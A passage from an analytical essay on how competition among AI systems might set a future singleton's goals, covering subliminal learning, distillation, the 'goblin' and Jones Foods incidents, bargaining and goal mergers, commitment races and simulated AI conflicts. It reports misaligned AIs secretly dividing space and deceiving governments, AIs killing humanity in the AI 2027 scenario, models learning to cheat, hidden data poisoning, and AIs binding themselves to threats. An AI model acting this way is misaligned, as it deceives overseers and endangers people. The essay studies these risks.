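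*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) is more sceptical and suggests that activity on Moltbook may be a thin imitation of how people behave online. This is hard to rule out, because language models are trained on a great deal of human conversation and might reproduce its norms. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds many of the statistical patterns of human communities in the site's first eight months, but mentions continuing doubts about whether all the users are AI agents. In any case, posting on a forum doesn't change an agent's weights, though Moltbook could affect later models if developers trained them on its posts.

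### Training on another model's output

Developers often train one model on text written by another. The distillation that the White House objected to in its memo is an example, and AI-written text also gets into training data by accident. Training on this text changes a model's weights, so it could produce the lasting effect that the argument depends on.

One model can pass a trait to another through text that has nothing to do with that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. In the method described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything else and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers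 that it loves cats.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation assumes that the teacher and the student began with the same weights. Suppose training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. Its answers to unrelated questions then change by about Jδ, where the matrix *J* converts small changes in weights into changes in answers. A student that still has the original weights now takes a small training step to bring its answers closer to the teacher's. The step points in the direction JᵀJδ, and its overlap with the teacher's own change is

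δᵀJᵀJδ = |Jδ|² ≥ 0.

The overlap can't be negative, so learning to imitate the teacher's numbers also tends to move the student's weights in the direction of the teacher's other changes. If the student had started from different weights, *J* would be a different matrix and the overlap could be negative.

Competing laboratories usually train their own base models, which limits the hidden traits that rivals could pass to one another. These traits would mostly pass between models from the same developer, or between models that different companies build on the same open-weight model.

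Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the effect can occur without the condition but is usually much weaker. When the teacher and student were the same small model, 97 percent of students came to favour the teacher's animal more than any student in the control group did, typically by about 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, 19 percent did, typically by less than one point.

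Sharing a base model mattered less when the student wrote the text and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave each possible next word. With this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But a developer copying a rival's closed model will usually see only its answers, not its full probabilities.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found it only when they used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when it was given the same introductory prompt as in training, but in only 13 percent when the prompt was empty, close to the original rate of 9 percent. Tang and colleagues, however, found the effect after training all of a model's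 weights. Both groups mostly tested small models and preferences about animals, so we can't infer much from either result about whether deceptiveness could pass between frontier systems.

Traits can pass between unrelated models more easily in ordinary prose. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which a simple set of concise answers passed biases from one family of models to another. None of the defences they tried reliably detected the biases in the data.

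While testing an early version of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found that the model sometimes behaved as if it had instructions to protect Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company from one of Anthropic's own experiments. The model's training data had accidentally included about 150,000 published transcripts from that experiment, without the prompts that explained the fiction. Anthropic trained the model further on responses based on those of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the transcripts had not affected, and this removed most of the behaviour. The company thinks it very unlikely that the transcripts affected the model more broadly.

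OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) follows an odd verbal habit across several generations of models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent. OpenAI eventually traced this to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose training had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its uses of "goblin". The habit also grew in responses without the personality. OpenAI then used some of the models' own answers as training data, which reinforced the habit.

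GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality and was the first model in the series to start from a new base. It still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the model's fine-tuning data. A habit can therefore survive a change of base model if the fine-tuning data contains examples of it. This is better evidence of a lasting change than any of the experiments on conversation or memory, but it concerns a harmless quirk that one company's models passed to their successors.

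Distillation is the more likely way for traits to pass between rivals, and it mostly runs from the leader to its followers. The copied traits may therefore shape the singleton, but only if a follower overtakes the leader and wins.

### Training together

Developers can also train several AI systems at once by letting them interact and rewarding each for its own results. The responses each system learns, which are stored in its weights, then depend partly on how its partners behave.

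*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser, 2026) found that agents learned to cooperate when they trained with varied partners. The agents learned to adapt to each partner during a game, which made them open to extortion because a partner could make giving in their best reply. When both sides could extort each other, they ended up cooperating. Akbir is less optimistic about such training because in many earlier experiments agents fell into mutual defection and rarely got out of it.

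What agents learn together may be useful only with the partners they had. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* that agents trained to collaborate often let others do the work and then fail with new partners. They got more reliable results by making agents cautious about what a partner might do. This matters for the argument about singletons because a system that has only learned how to handle particular rivals may behave quite differently once they are gone.

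*You Only Align Once* (2026) reports that a cooperative habit did carry over from one game to another. The researchers trained a Qwen model to cooperate in one game, then put 100 copies in another where agents compete for resources and trade. Although a prompt told them to exploit others, 91.5 percent of their trades succeeded, compared with 21.6 percent for untrained copies with the same prompt. In a related test, adding three of the trained agents to groups of Llama or Mistral models raised cooperation to at least 85 percent. Training had changed the Qwen agents' weights, but the Llama and Mistral agents were only responding to the agents around them and might have stopped cooperating once the trained agents left.

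Rival laboratories have little reason to let their best models train together. Each model is more likely to train against copies of itself or open-weight models, so it might learn how to compete in general without learning much from its actual rivals.

### Helping to build the next model

An AI system could have its most lasting influence by helping to build its successor. Developers already use models for parts of this work, including to help remove unwanted traits. Anthropic used an older model's responses to repair Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from training and find the reward that caused the goblins.

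Agents that write the next model's exercises and judge its answers could pass on habits they have picked up. If they have picked up the habit of accepting cheating, they will reward the next model for it, and what began as a change in the agents' context will end up in the new model's weights. Vaid treats this possibility as an open problem, but cites several studies in which models that learned to cheat on some tasks in training went on to cheat on unrelated ones.

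Hu and colleagues observed part of this process. An agent that assigned work could come to prefer agents that cheated, without copying their trick. Cheating solutions also sometimes survived when a system chose among several candidates. Adding a reviewer let fewer through, but the reviewer also rejected some honest solutions.

None of these experiments traces a trait from one developer's system into the successor to a rival's system. There is some evidence for each step separately, namely that agents copy one another, that their output gets into training data, and that this data changes later models. It is unclear whether an important trait would survive all three steps.

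### Growth and correction

Small differences grow when each copy of a habit makes the next copy more likely. In the naming game, every agent that adopts a letter makes it a safer choice for the others, much as in the squared urn. Training on a model's own output can have a similar effect. If each generation used a word 2.75 times as often as the one before (a rise of 175 percent), and its output became the next generation's training data, developers would have to filter out at least 64 percent of the examples containing the word to stop the habit from growing.

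Developers can also reverse the process. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, stopped rewarding creature metaphors and filtered creature words out of its training data. Human feedback can have the same effect, since people who rate a model's answers will mark down habits they dislike. If every company's raters want similar things, their feedback should make competing models more alike and remove some of what each had picked up. But feedback can create a habit as easily as remove one, as happened with the goblins.

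Correction works best on traits that people can see. Users and employees noticed the goblins, and a search for a few words could find them in the data, but no such search would reveal a preference hidden in lists of numbers. Correction also takes time. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause, so it could only add an instruction to suppress the habit in Codex. If a takeoff shortened the gap between generations to days, a trait might pass through several generations before anyone understood where it came from.

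Even successful retraining may leave gaps. Anthropic researchers who investigated why Claude 4 models had misbehaved in tests as autonomous agents concluded that the safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, and that outside chat the models fell back on tendencies from their original training data. A trait picked up from other AI systems' text could likewise disappear from everyday use and return in a situation that the later training did not cover. Having no rivals left would be such a situation, since no developer can give a model real experience of it beforehand.

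## How would bargains and mergers set the winner's goals?

Contenders could also end their rivalry by agreement. If two AI systems expect that both would lose something in a fight, each may prefer to settle. If they settle by creating a successor to replace them both, that successor could be a singleton whose goals come from the terms of the deal.

AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, has an ending of this kind. An American AI, Agent-5, and a Chinese one, DeepCent-2, both pursue goals their makers never intended, and each urges its own country to arm against the other. In 2029 they propose a peace deal in which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 has a mixture of the two AIs' own goals, though people believe it wants America and China to flourish, and in 2030 it kills humanity. The scenario illustrates how a rivalry could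 shape a singleton, since a weaker DeepCent-2, or one with different goals, would have led to a different Consensus-1. It is fiction, however, so it isn't evidence that AIs would behave this way.

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides information from the other. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that managers act in the owners' interests. Dai suggested that AIs could merge without this lasting problem. They would build a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions (a utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it) and give it everything they knew and owned. They would need to check its goals only once, while building it. An agreement like this,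 in which several agents replace themselves with one that serves a compromise between their goals, is a *goal merger*. If merging is as easy as Dai supposed, a whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton.

Similarly, Hibbard (2014) thought in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that there would probably be several superintelligent systems, each serving its own group of people. He suggested that the systems might conclude that competition endangered those people and negotiate a shared utility function, much as people cooperate through politics and trade.

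### What strength is worth in a bargain

The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard model of bargaining in 1950. The model consists of a set of possible agreements and a fallback, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. Esteban and Sakovics describe the fallback as the outcome of a presumably wasteful interaction that follows disagreement. For rival AIs, that interaction could be a war. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks.

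Suppose AIs A and B dispute one unit of resources, each values resources in proportion to their amount, and a war would destroy 20 percent of them. If A would win with probability 0.7, war is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to A and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to B. If the agreement gives A a share of *x*, Nash's solution maximises

(x − 0.56)(1 − x − 0.24).

This is largest when x is 0.66, which leaves B with 0.34. Peace saves 0.2 of the resources, and each side gets its fallback plus half of that saving.

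If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9 before they bargain, the fallbacks become 0.72 and 0.08, and the shares become 0.82 and 0.18. In general, A's share is 0.8p + 0.1, where *p* is its chance of winning, so each percentage point A adds to its chance adds 0.8 points to its share. A singleton formed this way would preserve the balance of power at the time of the deal, even if that balance came from luck.

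More destructive weapons would make each side's share depend less on the balance of power. If war would destroy half the resources, the same rise in A's chances would increase its share only from 0.60 to 0.70. If war would destroy everything, the two would split the resources equally however strong A was.

The example also shows why B might attack early. B can expect 0.24 from a war now but only 0.18 from a deal after A has grown stronger. So it will prefer war to waiting, unless A commits now to a deal it can't reopen later.

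The shares depend on each side's values and attitude to risk as well as its strength. Suppose B also cares about the people a war would kill, and counts their deaths as a loss of 0.2. Its fallback drops to 0.04, and its agreed share drops from 0.34 to 0.24. Risk aversion also lowers B's share. If B didn't care about the deaths but valued resources by the square root of their amount, so that each extra unit mattered less, its share would be about 0.23.

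AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes an extreme case. Two misaligned AIs put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent, yet they get three quarters of outer space in a deal with Elara-3, an AI that represents the United States and its allies. The formula above would give them 18 percent of it. Elara-3 gives up so much because it wants to prevent deaths and would rather accept a small share than risk losing everything.

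For Nash's solution to give the two AIs 75 percent, Elara-3 would have to value war at about −0.4, on a scale where 0 means getting no resources and 1 means getting them all. That value may be reasonable if the war could kill most of humanity. But it means a singleton's goals could come mainly from the weaker side, if that side cared less about destruction.

### Why a weighted average may not be enough

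Dai's weighted average doesn't produce these shares by itself. If A's goals have a weight of *w*, the merged AI maximises

wx + (1 − w)(1 − x).

Moving one unit of resources from B's goals to A's adds A's weight, *w*, to the total and subtracts B's weight, 1 − *w*. If A's weight is 0.66, every such move raises the total, so the merged AI spends everything on A's goals. B would do better by going to war, so it will refuse to merge. If the weights are equal, every split gives the same total, and the merged AI has no reason to choose one over another.

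Maximising a weighted sum of the parties' utilities can leave the merged AI's choice undetermined, and a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi doesn't change this. The theorem concerns policies that are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) explains that if the parties have the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, a Pareto optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. In the example, every way of dividing the whole unit is Pareto optimal, and every one maximises the sum when the weights are equal. This is consistent with the theorem, but equal weights don't determine which split the merged AI will choose.

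The simplest remedy is for the merged AI to spend a fixed 66 percent of the resources on A's goals and 34 percent on B's, so that the two sets of goals would never compete for the same resources again.

A lottery would give both parties the same expected payoffs. They could build an AI that serves only A with probability 0.66 and only B otherwise. The balance of power would set these odds. But the resulting singleton would be quite different, because it would have none of the loser's goals.

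A weighted sum can work if the goals have diminishing returns. If both parties value resources by their logarithm, the merged AI maximises

w log x + (1 − w) log(1 − x),

which is largest when x equals *w*. A weight of 0.66 then gives A exactly 66 percent. With square roots instead of logarithms, the same weight would give A 79 percent. The parties therefore need to know how quickly each other's returns diminish before they can agree on weights.

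Some goals can't be divided. If each AI needed 90 percent of the resources to achieve anything, a 66–34 split would be useless to both, and they could gain only from a lottery for all the resources. War, their fallback, would be worth nothing to either side, since only 80 percent of the resources would survive it. Nash's solution would then give the two sides equal odds of winning the lottery, however much stronger A was.

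In a second message, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) pointed out that two AIs that are rational by the usual standard may refuse to merge into another rational AI but agree to merge into an "irrational" one. For example, they might want an AI that would rather toss a coin between their goals than pursue either. Standard decision theory rules out such a preference, because a lottery can't be better than its best possible result. So a singleton formed by merger might not have the single utility function that theorists often expect of a superintelligence.

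### What happens when the parties disagree about the future

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties share the same beliefs, and rival AIs may not. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out how a machine should act for two parties who disagree about what will happen. If its policy is Pareto optimal, it has to judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs. It also has to change their weights over time:

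new weight ∝ original weight × probability the party gave to what the machine observed.

Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and one gives an event a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.2. If the event happens, multiplying each party's weight by its probability gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Rescaled to add up to 1, the new weights are 0.8 and 0.2. After a second event like this, they are about 0.94 and 0.06.

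Both parties agree to this because it works like a bet that each expects to win. The first party thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its weight will rise to 0.8 and a 20 percent chance that it will fall to 0.2, so it expects a weight of 0.68. The second party believes the reverse, so it also expects 0.68. Both prefer this to a permanent weight of 0.5.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 27. Splitting the cake evenly would give each of them 20. Critch proves that every policy with fixed weights is worse for at least one of them.

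A singleton built on this principle could keep changing its priorities long after its creators were gone. The creators' relative power would affect only the starting weights. If B started with a weight of 0.34 against A's 0.66, and an event happened that B had given a probability of 0.8 and A had given 0.2, B's weight would rise to 0.67. The weaker contender could gain most of the influence by making better predictions.

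The result depends on the parties knowing each other's beliefs and continuing to disagree. Critch calls this unrealistic when one party knows the other has seen evidence it hasn't. The less informed party would then want to learn from the other, perhaps by giving up some control over the machine in return. AIs that shared all their evidence might have little left to bet on, so their weights would hardly change. The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights, since a policy that serves one party and ignores the other is Pareto optimal too.

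### Checking and enforcing the deal

Dai expected that checking a new AI's goals while it was being built would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI was running. That is plausible for a program whose utility function is written out separately, but less so for today's neural networks, whose goals nobody can read directly from the weights, let alone average with another network's. AI 2027 treats this kind of merger as impossible today but easy once someone has solved how to align superintelligence, because an AI that can be aligned to its developer's instructions could be aligned to a treaty instead. If this is right, contenders that raced ahead without solving alignment could not merge reliably.

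The parties would also have to make sure that neither had sabotaged the joint system. A dishonest partner could try to hide a bias in the training data. An experiment by Draganov and colleagues suggests that this could be hard to prevent, because ordinary-looking answers passed on biases that no defence reliably detected.

Each side also has a reason to lie about its strength. If A's true chance of winning is 0.7 but it convinces B that the chance is 0.9, it gets 0.82 of the resources instead of 0.66. Honest mistakes can be dangerous too. If each AI has its own estimate of its chance of winning, both can prefer a deal to war only if

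0.8 × (A's estimate + B's estimate) ≤ 1,

so the two estimates can't add up to more than 1.25. If A puts its chance at 0.9 and B puts its own at 0.3, they can still find a deal that both prefer to war. If B puts its chance at 0.4, they can't. AIs that could inspect one another's forces would have fewer such disagreements, although an inspection might also reveal weaknesses to attack.

Bargaining may also lead an AI to change its goals before any merger. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) argues that an AGI could do this to make other agents treat it better. In the paper's example, AGIs can cooperate reliably only by building the intention to cooperate into their utility functions. If they had to compete fiercely enough for the resources they needed to survive, they might sacrifice almost all their original goals to influence others. Each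 would also fear that the others might cheat by changing their goals again. The final goals could then differ greatly from those that any developer chose, even if the AGIs never built a joint successor.

Even if the parties agree on a design, they still have to hand over power without giving either a chance to seize everything. In AI 2027, the two sides replace their systems in stages while each monitors the other. A side that broke the deal when the replacement was 30 percent complete would have to fight the new AIs on 30 percent of its own machines, as well as all of its opponent's forces.

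If the two sides start with equal forces, a defector at that point would be outnumbered by 1.3 to 0.7. But a much stronger side might not be deterred at first. If A has 70 percent of the machines and B has 30 percent, A could break the deal and still control a majority until the new AI was running on about 29 percent of A's machines. B would need some other protection until then.

The 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project has a slower handover. Consensus-1, which here enforces the division of space, runs on new chips that can run nothing else, and making enough of them takes nearly a year. Meanwhile, governments shut down roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a better AI. The deal could collapse at any time during that period. The author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, and then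 one in which it enforced a treaty upholding the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems, but the author admits this may only show a lack of imagination.

Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can rewrite their own goals. They could all adopt the same utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to confirm that they had. Once only two groups were left, there would be no third party, so the process might stop just short of a singleton.

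### Agreeing on what is fair

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists the four assumptions behind Nash's solution. The parties leave no possible gains unused. Parties in identical positions get the same treatment. The scale used to measure each party's utility doesn't affect the result. Removing agreements that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the result either.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution drops the last assumption and gives each party a gain in proportion to the most it could have gained. In the original example, each AI could gain at most 0.2 over its fallback, so this rule also gives A 0.66. Suppose that A can't get more than 0.66 in any peaceful deal, because B's machines occupy the rest and can't be moved. Nash's solution still gives A 0.66. But A's largest possible gain is now half of B's, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A one third of the resources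 saved by peace, and the shares become about 0.63 and 0.37. Both rules are reasonable, and each AI could sincerely believe that the one favouring it was fairer.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows how such a disagreement can prevent any deal. In one of its games, two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. The first option gives them 4 and 1, and the second gives them 2 each. A player that wants the largest total will choose the first, while one that wants to help whoever is worse off will choose the second. Nash's solution, which maximizes the product of the players' payoffs, is to toss a coin between the options. This gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either option alone. If two developers train their AIs to follow different rules, the AIs may choose different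 options and both get nothing.

Such failures occurred in simulated games when the AIs followed fixed norms. AIs that could switch between several norms cooperated more often. But a partner can exploit this flexibility by insisting on the norm that suits it best.

Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that greater intelligence might not solve the problem. Each bargaining rule favours one side, so the AIs would have to bargain over which rule to use, and they would need another rule to settle that. Some might refuse any offer they considered unfair, either because of their training or because they had tried to gain bargaining power by committing to refuse such offers.

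Torges compares this with differences between human cultures. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money and another can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. Offers from Western university students usually average 42 to 48 percent. In a study of fifteen small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 25 to 57 percent. Separately developed AIs might differ similarly, because each learns to deal with partners like those it met in training. How they divide the resources could therefore depend on what they learned during the rivalry, as well as on how strong each one is at the time.

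However, bargaining could still succeed despite this regress. The difference between 0.66 and 0.63 is small compared with the 0.2 that war would destroy, and both AIs would do better under either rule than by fighting. A disagreement about fairness leads to war only if at least one of them is rigid enough to reject a beneficial deal over it.

### Who is represented

In these models, a party gets a share because it can refuse the deal and leave the others worse off. Anyone who can't do that gets nothing unless one of the parties cares about them.

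In Hibbard's description of a privately owned AI, the AI maximises the sum of c(d) × u(d) over its owners, where u(d) measures how much owner *d* values an outcome and c(d) is that owner's weight, which might be proportional to the number of shares they hold. If A receives 66 percent of the resources in a merger, about 6.6 percent of the total would go towards the goals of someone who owns a tenth of A, and none towards the goals of someone with no shares in either AI.

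Hibbard also describes a fairer arrangement, in which everyone has equal weight and improvements for the least satisfied people count for more. He suggests that rules against harming anyone too severely might protect people who don't own an AI, but doubts they would be easy to enforce on several competing systems. He wants the law to treat AI designers as representatives of all humanity, with the public able to see how they design and manage their systems.

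An AI may not even represent the people it appears to serve. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, Elara-3 tells the White House about the whole deal, but the two misaligned AIs tell their host governments only about a public arms control treaty and keep the division of space secret. China's leaders help bring in an enforcer they don't understand, and later lose power.

If AIs merged, people without much power could lose a legal protection they had only because the AIs were separate. Hanson once suggested that if AIs kept the peace among themselves using the same laws that protected human property, people could live safely in an AI-run world, as retirees can in a foreign country. Dai replied in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves.

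Dai also suggested that an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down may be unable to merge with one that doesn't, because those people could later use their control to change the deal. If merging helps AIs compete a great deal, the ones most answerable to people would be at a disadvantage. The people in charge could avoid this by negotiating the merger themselves, for example through a joint project between developers, but they would have to give up or share some of their control.

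People with no bargaining power could still do well if one of the AIs cared about them even slightly. If A spent a tenth of its 0.66 share on human welfare, people would receive 6.6 percent of all the resources, which could be enormous if the AIs were dividing the solar system. The other AI might also agree to leave people alone, since it would give up little by doing so. In the 2026 scenario, the misaligned AIs have little interest in the Earth and willingly leave it to Elara-3. In AI 2027, neither AI cares about human preferences, so neither has a reason to ask for such a term.

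## What could threats and commitments leave behind?

A party to a bargain can sometimes improve its share by giving up options. The economist Thomas Schelling made this idea central to the study of nuclear strategy in the 1960s. In his account, weapons alone don't make a threat credible. The threatener must also convince others that it will act, and one way to do so is to limit its own future choices. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) applies this account to language models.

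The usual illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. Clifton uses these payoffs, with A's listed first:

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A drives on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If A throws its steering wheel out of the window and B sees this, B can only swerve and get −1 or crash and get −10. B swerves, and A gets 1. But if both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash and each gets −10, the worst outcome in the table.

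A takes a gamble if it binds itself when it can't see what B is doing. Suppose B has a probability *r* of binding itself at the same moment and otherwise swerves. Binding gives A an average of 1 − 11r, while swerving gives it −r, so binding is better if *r* is below 10 percent. A worse crash lowers that threshold, to 1 percent if a crash gives A −100 instead of −10.

### The race to commit first

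In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will give in to credible threats unless it worries enough about its reputation. When two agents like this meet, the one that commits first can largely dictate what the other does. Each therefore has a reason to commit early, before it has learned much about the other or thought carefully about the commitment.

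The Chicken payoffs show how an agent can think for too long before committing. If its rival commits first, the agent gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. If they crash, it gets −10 instead of 1, a loss of 11. Suppose another day of thought gives the rival a 10 percent chance to commit first. The agent then loses 0.2 on average by waiting, so the extra day is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a crash by at least about 2 percentage points.

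The outcome of this race depends on the order in which agents learn about each other, which may differ from the order of events. A commitment made on Monday can't influence a rival's decision to commit on Tuesday if the rival hasn't heard of it. The pressure to commit early may be worse if AIs can predict one another's reasoning, because a rival could then respond to a decision before anyone announces it.

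Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and are locked into war. In the bargaining example from the previous section, the two solutions differed by only 0.03 of the resources.

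Letting the parties watch each other may or may not help. Clifton points out that a country under close observation would find it hard to build a doomsday device in secret, so its rivals would be less likely to make a conflicting commitment without knowing about the device. But observation also makes threats more useful. In a game of chicken, a driver has little reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it happen.

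People rarely end up in such standoffs, but Kokotajlo argues that this may not hold for AIs. People can't easily bind themselves for life, whereas an AI might do so by altering its code. An AI might also be harder to retaliate against, or there might be no other powerful agents among whom a reputation for giving in would hurt it. He wasn't certain that the problem was a big one, though in 2020 he added that it was among the most important things to think about.

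### Wars that a binding promise could prevent

The political scientist James Fearon proposed three explanations for why rational parties would fight when a settlement could leave both better off. They may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to divide what they want or commit to a settlement.

Clifton thinks indivisible goods are the least plausible of the three. In an example from Robert Powell, two countries dispute a territory but trust the same war simulator. They could give the territory to the winner of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. But this works only if the loser accepts the result, so it still depends on commitment.

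A shift in power creates the commitment problem even when both sides know everything and can divide the resources as they like. This is why B preferred war to waiting in the earlier bargaining example, where A's chance of winning was about to rise from 0.7 to 0.9. More generally, B expects 0.8(1 − p) from a war at A's present chance *p*, and 0.9 − 0.8p′ from a deal at A's later chance p′, so it prefers war now if

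p′ − p > 0.125.

In the example, war would give A only 0.56. A could instead offer B a permanent share of 0.25, which would leave both better off than war. But once A was stronger, it would do better by reopening the deal, so B has no reason to believe the offer.

An AI could solve this problem if it could alter itself so that it would keep the promise, and prove that it had made the change. The same ability would let it make threats it could not withdraw. Human courts enforce contracts, but the law doesn't usually let people make a threat more credible by arranging to go to prison if they fail to carry it out.

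### How a taste for punishment could spread

An agent's threats can be credible without a deliberate commitment if it wants to punish people who treat it badly. Selection may not remove this desire, even though taking revenge leaves the agent worse off and repairs nothing. Guth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, argues that agents with an incentive to harm back can be more successful than those that let things go.

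Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the method behind this argument in 1992. In their *indirect evolutionary approach*, agents act rationally on whatever preferences they have, but material success determines which preferences spread. An agent that hates unfairness might reject a profitable offer, but this hatred will still spread if agents that have it earn more on average.

The ultimatum game shows how this could happen. Suppose the proposer has 10 units and can offer the responder either 5 or 1. Ordinary responders accept either offer, while punishers refuse 1, which leaves both sides with nothing. If proposers can tell the two types apart, they offer 5 to punishers and 1 to everyone else, so punishers earn more as responders without ever having to refuse an offer.

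If each agent is the proposer half the time and leaves copies in proportion to its average earnings, punishers that start as 1 percent of the population will make up about half of it after 13 generations.

Now suppose proposers can't tell the types apart but know that a share *q* of responders are punishers. An offer of 5 leaves the proposer with 5, while an offer of 1 earns it 9(1 − q) on average. The proposer therefore offers 1 whenever *q* is below 4/9, or about 44 percent. Punishers refuse that offer and earn nothing, while ordinary responders accept it and earn 1. If *q* is above 4/9, proposers offer every responder 5, so punishers earn no more than ordinary responders.

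Real cases may fall between the two. If proposers recognise a rare punisher with probability *d* and otherwise mistake it for an ordinary agent, it earns 5*d* on average as a responder. Punishing is the better strategy if *d* is above 20 percent, so proposers don't have to be very good at recognising punishers.

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) gives more general results for two-player games. When agents can see one another's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that it doesn't waste possible gains. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game's material payoffs, meaning that no player could earn more by changing only its own action.

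Hidden preferences may still matter in small groups. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, prove that a taste for punishing unfair offers can succeed there even when players are anonymous. For example, suppose a group of six has two punishers among its first five members, and proposers know how many punishers there are but not who they are. If the sixth member is an ordinary agent, everyone offers it 1. If it is a punisher, each of the three ordinary members faces three punishers among five possible responders and offers 5. The other two punishers each face only two, so they still offer 1, which the sixth member refuses. It receives an average of 3 instead of 1.

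Both conditions could hold for AI contenders. There may be only a few of them, and a rival can test how an open-weight model responds to unfair offers before dealing with it. A closed model that millions of people use will also develop a reputation.

But the punisher's success depends on others adjusting to it. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, points out that the usual models exclude agents committed to an action whatever they believe about the other player. Including such agents changes which strategies are stable. In the ultimatum example, a proposer committed to offering 1 can't offer a punisher more, so both get nothing. Punishers still earn more than ordinary responders if fewer than 80 percent of proposers are committed like this, but they now sometimes lose by carrying out their threats.

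Spite, or harming others without provocation, can also help an AI when only relative strength matters. Suppose each contender has 10 units of strength, and an AI can destroy 3 units of a rival's strength by using up 1 of its own. With two contenders, its share of their combined strength rises from 50 to about 56 percent. With ten, its share falls from 10 to about 9.4 percent, because the other eight benefit without giving up any strength. Rivalry may therefore favor spite most when only two contenders are left, shortly before one of them wins.

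Training could produce any of these dispositions without a population of competing AIs. Torges suggests that an AI might learn to reject unfair offers by imitating people who reject them. Akdeniz and van Veelen review several evolutionary explanations for this human behaviour in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, but a model could copy it without having faced the same evolutionary pressures.

### Language models in simulated conflicts

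Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a simple security dilemma. In each period, two agents simultaneously chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent were attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Each model played 20 games under each of four conditions, 320 in total.

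| Condition | Games ending in war | Wars starting in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81% | 59 of 65 |
| Two agents, known to last ten periods | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Two agents with public messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |

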